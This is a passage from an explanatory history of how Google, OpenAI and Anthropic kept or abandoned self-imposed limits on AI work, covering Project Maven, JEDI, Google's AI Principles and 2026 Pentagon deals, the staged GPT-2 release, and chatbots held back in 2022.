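The employees had asked Pichai to cancel the contract at once, but he did not. Google kept working on Maven until March 2019. "Google Cloud honors its contracts", Greene wrote in June 2018. Google therefore lost no secured revenue by withdrawing, but it gave up follow-on business that might have been worth many times as much and weakened its position with a customer it badly wanted.

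Even the protesters were unsure how much more Google had given up. In an email to the petition's signers, the organizers celebrated and said that Greene had promised not to pursue "similar" Defense Department contracts. The Intercept reported on the day of the announcement that Google had not committed to refusing other military contracts involving AI. Greene's division was still competing for JEDI and for an $8 billion contract to supply the department with email and document software. BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) describes Google as unlikely to win either contract even before the protests, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. The article also reports that the dispute hurt Google's chances further.

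In March 2019, as the contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, emailed staff, repeating that Google would not renew it but adding that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google Cloud. According to The Intercept, which obtained the email, he called this "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services". An internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Walker did not name the contractor or say which tasks it would run there, so Google's computers may have hosted the same kind of image analysis that its engineers had stopped building. He also said that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

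Four months later, The Intercept (2019) reported a similar complaint from some Google employees. They said the company was still helping bring advanced AI to the Pentagon and the police by giving money and technical support to startups that sold to them. Such support is what one would expect if Google mainly wanted to avoid more bad publicity, though it also fits a narrow promise about Google's own AI and engineers.

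Official records have not helped outsiders decide between these readings. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that the Pentagon had barred the release of all 5,000 pages of its documents on Google's part in Maven. In a 2018 memo, the Pentagon said the documents contained "critical infrastructure security information". Most of what the public knows about Google's reasons therefore comes from leaked emails and from employees who described meetings to reporters, and many of those employees wanted the contract to end.

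## Google's AI Principles in use, 2018 to 2026

Google published its AI Principles too late for them to explain why it gave up Project Maven, but they applied to every decision it made after June 7, 2018. They set out seven aims, such as benefiting society and avoiding unfair bias. Google then listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
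- weapons, and other technologies that mainly serve to injure people or directly help someone injure them
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in breach of internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. The weapons ban was the most concrete item, but its scope depended on what counted as a technology's main purpose. Software that sorts drone footage might fall outside the ban even if someone later used the results to aim a missile. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When judging a use, it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, a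 distinction it relied on again in 2026. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how Google would be accountable for following the principles.

### How the reviews worked

In a December 2018 update, Google described the internal review procedure it had set up. A responsible innovation team made the first assessments, a group of senior experts advised, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. By then they had completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, reviewers asked for changes to some, and Google held back "a small number".

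The cloud division, which sold to the Pentagon, added its own committees. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes one of four senior executives who reviewed early-stage deals for custom AI. Decisions had to be unanimous, so one doubtful member could hold a deal for further review. But the committee had no members from outside Google, and the company chose which of its decisions to publish.

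Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, mostly for products using generative AI. Google was also making the reviews part of its general risk management. The list of excluded applications now included a warning, absent from the 2018 text, that "this list may evolve".

### The JEDI withdrawal

The principles had their first large test within four months. The Defense Department wanted one company to build the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud-computing system that would hold classified data, under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. On October 8, 2018, four days before bids were due, Google dropped out of the bidding.

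Google gave two reasons for withdrawing in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*. The company "couldn't be assured that [the contract] would align with our AI principles", and parts of the contract were "out of scope with our current government certifications". Google also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single winner, saying that if several companies could have shared the contract, "we would have submitted a compelling solution for portions of it".

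Google would probably have lost the Pentagon contract. According to BNN Bloomberg, it had the "Moderate" level of FedRAMP, the federal security approval for cloud services, while Amazon and Microsoft had the "High" level for sensitive data. Amazon was already the CIA's main cloud provider, and competitors complained that only Amazon was likely to meet some of the Pentagon's requirements. Google's managers could have known all of this months before October.

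The certification problem was partly a matter of conscience, because nine engineers had refused to build the air gap. But they refused before the principles existed, so their part in the outcome counts as staff pressure. BNN Bloomberg also reported that the feature was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have assigned other engineers to it.

The remark about sharing the contract is harder to interpret. Google may have been happy to do military cloud work and only disliked its chances of winning. The remark could also fit the principles, because a sole supplier would have had to host whatever the military wanted, including weapons programs, while one of several suppliers could decline some of the work. The principles did not clearly forbid JEDI, since they excluded AI for weapons but did not mention renting out computers and storage to a military. Google's wording, that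 it could not be "assured", suggests the company saw a risk of breaking its promise later.

Other firms' behavior gives some support to the idea that the promise influenced Google's decision. Like Google, IBM and Oracle disliked the single award and had poor chances, yet both submitted bids, and the Pentagon eliminated them in April 2019. Neither had promised to stay out of weapons work or had just been through a staff revolt. On the other hand, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) noted that some people questioned why the principles ruled out JEDI while Google kept working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. DCD, a trade publication on data centers, judged that Dragonfly probably conflicted with several items on the excluded list. If Google applied its principles only where employees had just revolted, fear of another revolt may explain much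 of its decision on JEDI.

If Google had a one-in-twenty chance of winning the full $10 billion Pentagon contract, it gave up $500 million in expected revenue, or $50 million a year over ten years. The one-in-twenty chance is a guess, and $10 billion was the contract's maximum value. The first term was only two years, after which the Pentagon could reconsider.

The Pentagon awarded the $10 billion contract to Microsoft in October 2019, but Amazon sued, a judge halted the work in early 2020, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021. Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, was worth up to $9 billion and had several suppliers, as Google had wanted. Google won a share in December 2022 alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as reported in The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google's withdrawal therefore delayed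 its entry into the market by about four years, and may also have affected its standing with the Pentagon.

Google's managers could not have known in 2018 that JEDI would collapse, so the cost they expected is a better measure of their sacrifice, and it was also modest. The weapons ban was still in force when Google took part in the replacement contract in 2022, so Google evidently thought it could sell cloud services to the military without breaking the ban. The principles probably made withdrawing from JEDI easier to decide on and much easier to explain, but they are less likely to have changed the outcome.

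### Face recognition and other refusals

Google's decision not to sell general-purpose face recognition is a clearer case of the principles constraining the company. Customers would have used the product through an API, an interface that lets their own software send images to Google's system. In 2018 the cloud division's reviewers proposed not to offer it, and the executive council, which existed only because of the principles, agreed. Google said in 2021 that it had done so "despite potential business opportunities". It was not missing any certificate for this market, and Amazon was selling face recognition to police departments at the time.

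Even so, the promise may have added little. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said at a conference in 2011 that the company had built face recognition technology and decided to withhold it. If Google was already reluctant seven years before it wrote the principles, the principles may have recorded an existing preference, like the treaties von Stein studied. Google also described the decision as a pause, to last until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Part of its motive, then, was that the technology was not ready. In its 2021 report, Google was still working on making image recognition equally reliable for all skin tones.

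Google's restraint on face recognition lasted through at least one product launch. After several years of work, the company released a tool that recognizes only celebrities, with tight limits on its use. Before the launch, it hired the nonprofit BSR to assess the tool's effects on human rights. In 2020, Google claimed to be the first major company to decide against selling general face recognition. The revenue it gave up is unknown because Google has never published an estimate.

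The reviews also stopped a credit-scoring product. In 2019 a cloud committee concluded that software judging people's creditworthiness could disadvantage women and racial minorities, which conflicted with the principle on unfair bias. The committee looked again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion. Meanwhile, the four executives turned down many customers who asked Google to build custom versions. The cloud division then paused all development of such systems, and the pause was still in place in late 2021.

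This is probably the best evidence that the principles changed ordinary business. Google named the principle involved, refused customers who were ready to pay, and got little publicity for it. The main other explanation is legal risk, because US law forbids discrimination in lending and a supplier of biased software might expect lawsuits. Google's account does not separate the two motives, and no outsider has published the committee's records.

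In other cases, the reviewers restricted how Google released its work. They approved synthetic speech for Google's own products, with user consent, but refused to let researchers publish the underlying models, because someone could use them for impersonation. In 2021 the executive council let research on large language models continue but ruled that no such model could launch without a full review. That rule is relevant to Google's decision to hold back its chatbot.

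### Google removes the pledges

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with a shorter set that dropped the promises about weapons and surveillance, which had lasted more than six and a half years. In *Responsible AI*, a blog post explaining the change, Google senior vice president James Manyika and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had published common standards companies could follow. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which they believed democracies should lead and companies and governments should work together to support national security.

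Only the competition argument explains the change. Common standards such as the US government's risk management framework cover how a company should look for problems but don't specify which weapons it should refuse to build. The spread of AI might justify a more precise ban. Competition is a direct reason to drop a limit that rivals do not observe, and it is the pressure that the erosion account predicts. Fortune (2025) pointed to another possible influence, reporting that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

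Part of the old list survived in softer form. Google said it would "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would weigh whether benefits substantially outweighed risks. It would also still consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology. When a reporter asked about the weapons and surveillance pledges, a spokesperson pointed to the post, which did not mention them.

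Nothing stopped Google from doing this, because the principles were a web page and the company had warned in 2023 that the list could change. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis later insisted the principles "haven't changed". But Google (2026) referred in its annual report to principles "which we updated last year".

### The classified agreement of 2026

In July 2025, five months after the change, Google signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Defense Department. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed similar ones. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported on it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The prototypes were meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" in areas including warfighting and intelligence. Custom work of that kind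 would have been hard to reconcile with the 2018 list.

In December the department launched GenAI.mil, an internal AI service running on Gemini, Google's main model. It grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in six months (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Google, which had once struggled to get the right certificates, had the service largely to itself until ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in late August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

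Classified work followed in April 2026. Google amended its existing contract so that the military could use Gemini on secret networks for "any lawful government purpose", its version of the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had refused. The Information first reported the terms, and other outlets described them:

- Both sides state that the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise.
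- Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Experts told Nolan that the clause about surveillance and weapons puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, read the terms as requiring Google to remove any safety filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and Google's gave none, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified terms.

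Google defended the agreement with the distinction it had drawn in 2018. A spokesperson said that giving the Pentagon access to its models stopped short of building custom ones and was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that the company also said it remained committed to a public and private "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google's 2018 promise had covered what it would not build itself, but this statement described what it thought others should not do with its models, on networks where it could not see how they were used.

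Google had still withdrawn from one military project two months earlier. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), it entered a $100 million contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, was among the successful applicants, and pulled out on February 11 after an internal ethics review. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of Bloomberg's story, says that some Google employees working on the project were disappointed and that OpenAI, Palantir and xAI stayed in.

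Google gave a commercial reason in public for declining to build drone software and kept its ethics review quiet. Companies usually do the opposite, which makes the ethics review more believable as the real cause. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons a year earlier. Either the reviewers were still following habits formed under the old rule, or executives were reluctant to build drone software regardless of the principles. In both cases, this refusal did not depend on the written ban, which makes it a little harder to credit the ban with earlier refusals.

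### Staff leverage in 2018 and 2026

On April 27, 2026, while Google was still negotiating, more than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking the company to refuse all classified work. Besides raising moral objections, they argued that Google cannot monitor what its models do on classified networks, which have no connection to the internet, so harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The next day, Bloomberg cited a report that Google had signed the deal.

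| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 4,000 by May, later close to 5,000 | About 600 when sent, about 1,000 a week later |
| Time to apply pressure | Three months, on a contract with ten more to run | About a day between the letter and news of the deal |
| Rivals | Amazon was willing to do the work | Seven other suppliers agreed to classified use |
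| Rule that staff could cite | "Don't be evil" | Revised principles with no weapons ban |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google went ahead |

The number of signatures probably matters less than the other differences in the table. The 2018 protesters asked Google to give up a small contract, which management could do by letting it expire. In 2026 employees asked Google to turn down the Defense Department, which had just punished Anthropic for refusing. The department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that shuts a company out of certain government purchasing. The Next Web cited the threat of the same label as one reason the letter had so little effect.

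Employees also had less leverage. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might replace some of them. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly told staff that it was negotiating or had signed. A third of the letter's signers asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation.

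Objections from senior staff did not prevail either. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, publicly criticized mass surveillance and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner, then a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months lobbying colleagues and executives. Turner also wrote a framework of limits for government AI contracts, which, by Turner's account, Google never evaluated. More than 100 DeepMind employees had separately demanded that Google keep their research out of weapons, the same protection that DeepMind reportedly obtained when Google bought it.

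The missing pledge also weakened the protest. If Google had signed the agreement with the 2018 list still on its website, employees could have accused it of breaking its word, and journalists would have had a simple story. Google might have replied that Gemini is a general-purpose tool whose main purpose is not to injure anyone, which would have been a respectable defense under the 2018 wording, but it would have had to argue this in public. Because it had deleted the list 14 months earlier, it faced most of the criticism when there was no particular contract to protest.

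Some employees left afterwards. A Google director resigned in June, saying management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter, resigned in October over Google's existing military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described other departures from the lab. About a dozen employees had resigned in 2018, when Google could still let a contract lapse, whereas the later resignations came after it had signed.

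## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write paragraphs of coherent English, and said it was holding back the full version because people might misuse it. AI researchers at the time usually shared their models freely, and few labs had a stronger reputation for doing so than OpenAI. Over the next nine months, in what it called a staged release, the company published four successively larger versions while it and outside researchers looked for signs of harm.

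### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text, using 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 beat earlier records on several language tests without training for them. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, it got 70.7% right, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%.

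GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Later models soon wrote far better.

OpenAI worried mainly that convincing text would become easy to produce. Someone could use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate people online, flood social media with abuse, or automate spam and phishing. The company therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a research paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it, and let a few news outlets try a demo.

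OpenAI admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce its results. It argued only that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

### The 2015 promise against the Charter

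OpenAI favored publishing in its 2015 announcement, but in its Charter it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publishing. It quoted that sentence from the Charter when it announced GPT-2, and described the staged release as possibly an early case of such concerns.

The two promises conflicted only in part. OpenAI published a paper in February, so it kept part of the 2015 promise even then. But many researchers had taken the promise of openness to include code and models, and some felt betrayed.

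The Charter also did not require OpenAI to withhold anything, so releasing GPT-2 in full that February would not have broken it. It contained a forecast, but no threshold for danger and no procedure for deciding when a model had crossed one.

### Four releases

OpenAI did not initially plan a staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that the lab revised its position in May, when it began publishing larger versions of GPT-2 and sharing the biggest ones privately with research partners.

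| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

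OpenAI's early posts gave the first two model sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters, an error the company later corrected in the notes to its *gpt-2* code.

### What the studies found

Two Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to GPT-2 with a human editor.

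By November the Cornell team had credibility scores for three sizes of GPT-2. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter model 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full version. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) shows that the researchers surveyed people online on a different date for each model, beginning with 125 per story. Differences between the groups could therefore account for some of the gap in scores. OpenAI's reasoning also has a problem, because a lab that compares each model only with the one it has just released could justify releasing almost anything through a long series of small steps.

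The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI estimated in August that a useful detector would have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. Its own tool caught about 95% of the full model's text. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore have been written by people. OpenAI released the tool anyway, while admitting that it would also help people evade detection.

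Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each, and detectors often missed it. This showed that misuse was possible, but in November OpenAI reported finding only some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, with no code, instructions or actual cases. Spammers don't usually disclose their methods, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

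By then other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release, so the last months of delay served more to demonstrate the process than to protect against misuse.

### The argument over withholding it

Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. According to a post on Zeus News, The Guardian told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse", and Wired called GPT-2 too dangerous to make public. OpenAI benefited from the attention and ended its announcement with a call for job applicants. But it had headlines within a week, so if publicity had been its only aim, it would have had little reason to spend nine more months on studies with four outside institutions.

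Others thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. In a 2019 essay in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and editor at the magazine, distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know what they can do, so publishing them widely is the better defense. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous, pointing out that its showpiece story described the same unicorns as having one horn and then four. This second argument soon weakened when an OpenAI researcher showed that Zhang had linked to the wrong samples and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the showpiece.

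Zhang also objected that withholding models would damage science. Researchers check each other's claims by running the code, and if a leading lab stopped sharing, others might follow. Zhang accepted that a short delay could make sense and asked OpenAI to name a release date. OpenAI released the full model within the year but never committed to a date in advance.

Supporters of OpenAI's decision said access to AI is not always good. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang, argued that as AI becomes more powerful, it matters more that people use it for goals that benefit humanity. OpenAI's own defense depended less on how dangerous GPT-2 was than on the need for AI researchers to begin debating when to publish risky findings, as biologists and security experts had long done. On that view, a model too weak to do much harm was a good one to practice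 on.

The people involved later disagreed about the lesson. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic. Clark compared predicting AI's harms to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. He warned that this becomes a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the GPT-2 release as a case of "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap.

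Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, rejected that history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on a sudden leap and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. Brundage feared that the new account would make staff wait for overwhelming evidence of danger before slowing down. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology improves exponentially, a company that responds only to harm it can already see will respond too late.

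### Two students and $50,000

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, a team at Brown University published its own version. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reports that two master's students with no experience in language modeling did the work. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the text collections they tried.

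The Brown team released its model because so many other people could build one, and because large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI withheld its own full model for about nine months, but the Brown release gave the public a model of that size after six. OpenAI knew its lead was short because it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

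Some other developers also held back their models. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release its large GPT-2 model, and Grover's developers initially withheld their largest versions. Connor Leahy, who had trained a model with the same number of parameters as OpenAI's, explained in *Addendum* that he had decided not to release it after discussions with other people. His model also performed significantly worse than OpenAI's. But another team disagreed with withholding such models and put a full-size one online.

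Staged release can also fail through a leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Copying a model also keeps getting cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that matching GPT-2 took about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 and three hours of computing by January 2026.

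### Did the Charter hold GPT-2 back?

The Charter OpenAI cited predated the decision by nearly a year. Its wording fits the decision only loosely, because it allowed OpenAI to withhold a model but did not require it to.

OpenAI gave up little by keeping the promise. Its first commercial product came out in 2020, so the delay lost it no sales. The delay annoyed researchers, whose good opinion helped with hiring, but it also brought worldwide press coverage. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the delay, because OpenAI gave the full model away in November. Doubt about whether GPT-2 was ready is also a poor explanation, because OpenAI held the model back for working too well.

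Other developers' behavior is some evidence against the Charter's influence. Hugging Face and the Grover team also held models back, though neither was bound by the Charter. They were partly following OpenAI's example, so their decisions don't show what OpenAI would have done without the Charter, but they do show that worry about misuse could be reason enough to hold a model back.

No internal records have surfaced showing that managers wanted to publish but gave way because of the Charter. OpenAI's public quotation of the Charter is weak evidence. Brundage's account is stronger, because he was defending the decision against his former employer, though he was also defending his own work. It supports the idea that the concern about misuse was sincere. But in the remarks Nolan quotes, he mentions security experts and learning from each step, but not the Charter.

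OpenAI kept to its schedule after the headlines had faded and after the Brown team had made the delay largely pointless. A company worried only about its image would have had little reason to do so.

Without the Charter, there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that OpenAI would have published everything in February. The same people's fear of misuse probably explains both the Charter's sentence about publishing and the decision on GPT-2. The 2015 promise may have mattered more at the end, when OpenAI released the weights of a model it could have kept private, as it did with the next one, GPT-3.

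### Staged release after GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 only through an API, so customers could use the model but not download it. OpenAI (2024) recalled choosing this partly because the income would pay for research and partly because the company could cut off abusers, which it could not do after publishing the weights. Safety and revenue now favored the same choice, which makes it much harder to attribute the decision to a promise. The API also gave OpenAI a better view of misuse. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

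By then OpenAI also saw openness as a competitive tool. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI did, partly to make it harder for new rivals to get funding.

OpenAI gradually replaced staged release with iterative deployment, its term for releasing products early and correcting problems as they appear. In April 2025 it also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation, the main fear behind the GPT-2 decision, as a critical risk in its safety policy, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). That August it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. It released both on the same day,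 after its researchers had tried to train dangerous abilities into the larger one.

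## Two chatbots held back in 2022

By the middle of 2022, Google had LaMDA and Anthropic had the first version of Claude, both chatbots that could talk about almost any subject. Neither company had opened its chatbot to everyone when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Both said they had held back out of caution. But Google had its own data centers, tens of thousands of engineers and a search business to protect, while Anthropic was a year old, with about 50 employees and no product for sale. OpenAI had similar technology and released it, so the three labs offer something close to a controlled comparison.

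### Why Google kept LaMDA internal

In *LaMDA*, Google engineers Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) described conversation on any topic as probably one of the hardest tasks for a language model. They wanted LaMDA to be safe and "grounded", meaning that its factual statements should agree with outside sources. Chatbots of that generation often confidently stated falsehoods.

Two other engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, thought Google was being too slow. They had built a chatbot that could debate philosophy and make up puns, and they told colleagues that such programs would transform internet search. They asked Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox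 Business. At least once, executives said the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

Google's leaders gave different reasons after ChatGPT came out. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company was losing its competitive edge. Jeff Dean, who ran the AI division, replied that giving people wrong information carried far more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer*. Gizmodo reported that Dean and Pichai feared a chatbot's mistakes would reduce trust in Google's other products.

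Those remarks are good evidence that reputation mattered, because the executives were answering worried staff and could have given the nobler-sounding reason that Google's principles ruled out an early launch. Their concern was also commercial, since Google earns most of its money from ads beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for them.

One written rule, from 2021, did apply to LaMDA. It required a full review before any large language model could launch, and reviewers would have had good grounds to refuse a chatbot that invented facts. The principles and the fear of embarrassment therefore both gave Google reason to hold LaMDA back, and it had little to lose by waiting while no rival had a popular chatbot.

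Google treated its image generators similarly. In May 2022, its researchers described Imagen, which turns a written description into a picture, but released neither the code nor a public demo, citing possible misuse and social biases in the training data. Stability AI had fewer reservations and let anyone download its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, that August.

Google began giving limited access to both systems before ChatGPT's release. According to EncycloReader, Google launched an app called AI Test Kitchen in May 2022, at first for employees only, and planned to invite selected academics and policymakers. In August it let people in the United States sign up. The app offered only specific features, such as listing suggestions for reaching a goal, rather than open conversation. In November Google added a limited form of Imagen. This was a staged release, though much slower and narrower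 than OpenAI's release of GPT-2.

After ChatGPT came out, Google moved faster, and its executives became willing to take the reputational risk that had concerned them. The company announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to some users in the United States and Britain on March 21. The executives' concern proved justified when an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope and the parent company's shares lost about $100 billion in value in a day.

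The AI Principles did not change between November and March, so they cannot explain why Google first held LaMDA back and then released it. The reviews may have slowed the release and given cautious managers an argument for waiting. But Google dropped most of its caution once a competitor made waiting bad for business, which suggests it was weighing commercial risks.

### What Anthropic said about Claude

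Anthropic first explained its decision in writing in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on March 8, six days before it launched Claude. The company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments". It said it was now starting to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

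Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited fear of a race as the main reason the company held back its chatbot. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, places the decision in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. A lab that launches early gains customers, and the others then have to hurry. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

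In a 2026 podcast quoted by NDTV, Amodei said that Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said that Anthropic could release its model once OpenAI had started the race, and that waiting had "probably" gained the world a few months. If the decision dates from late August, waiting could have gained at most about three months, because OpenAI launched when it was ready.

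In *Anthropic*, Singh (2026) describes employees debating the release on the company's Slack. Those who wanted to wait worried that if Claude succeeded, every other lab would have a reason to rush out its own chatbot with less testing.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people at Anthropic, and most of it dates from after ChatGPT's success. A company that came to market second has an incentive to describe its lateness as a choice. The Slack messages from that summer would be much stronger evidence than any interview, but Anthropic has not published them. Futurism accused Amodei of "mythologizing" the episode. Still, the accounts agree on the main points, and the 2023 account dates from before Anthropic had much of a reputation to protect.

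### Could Anthropic have launched?

A serious rival explanation is that Anthropic was not ready for a public launch. An early ChatGPT-style launch would have needed engineers to run the service, people to handle abuse, and enough computing power to serve millions of users. Anthropic had about 50 employees. OpenAI was larger and had a partnership with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Anthropic has not said how much computing power it could have spared for public use in 2022.

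Anthropic had money when it decided to hold back its chatbot in the summer of 2022. It had raised $124 million in 2021 and another $580 million in April 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT came out, which was too late to have influenced the decision, but the collapse may have made Anthropic more careful with money afterwards.

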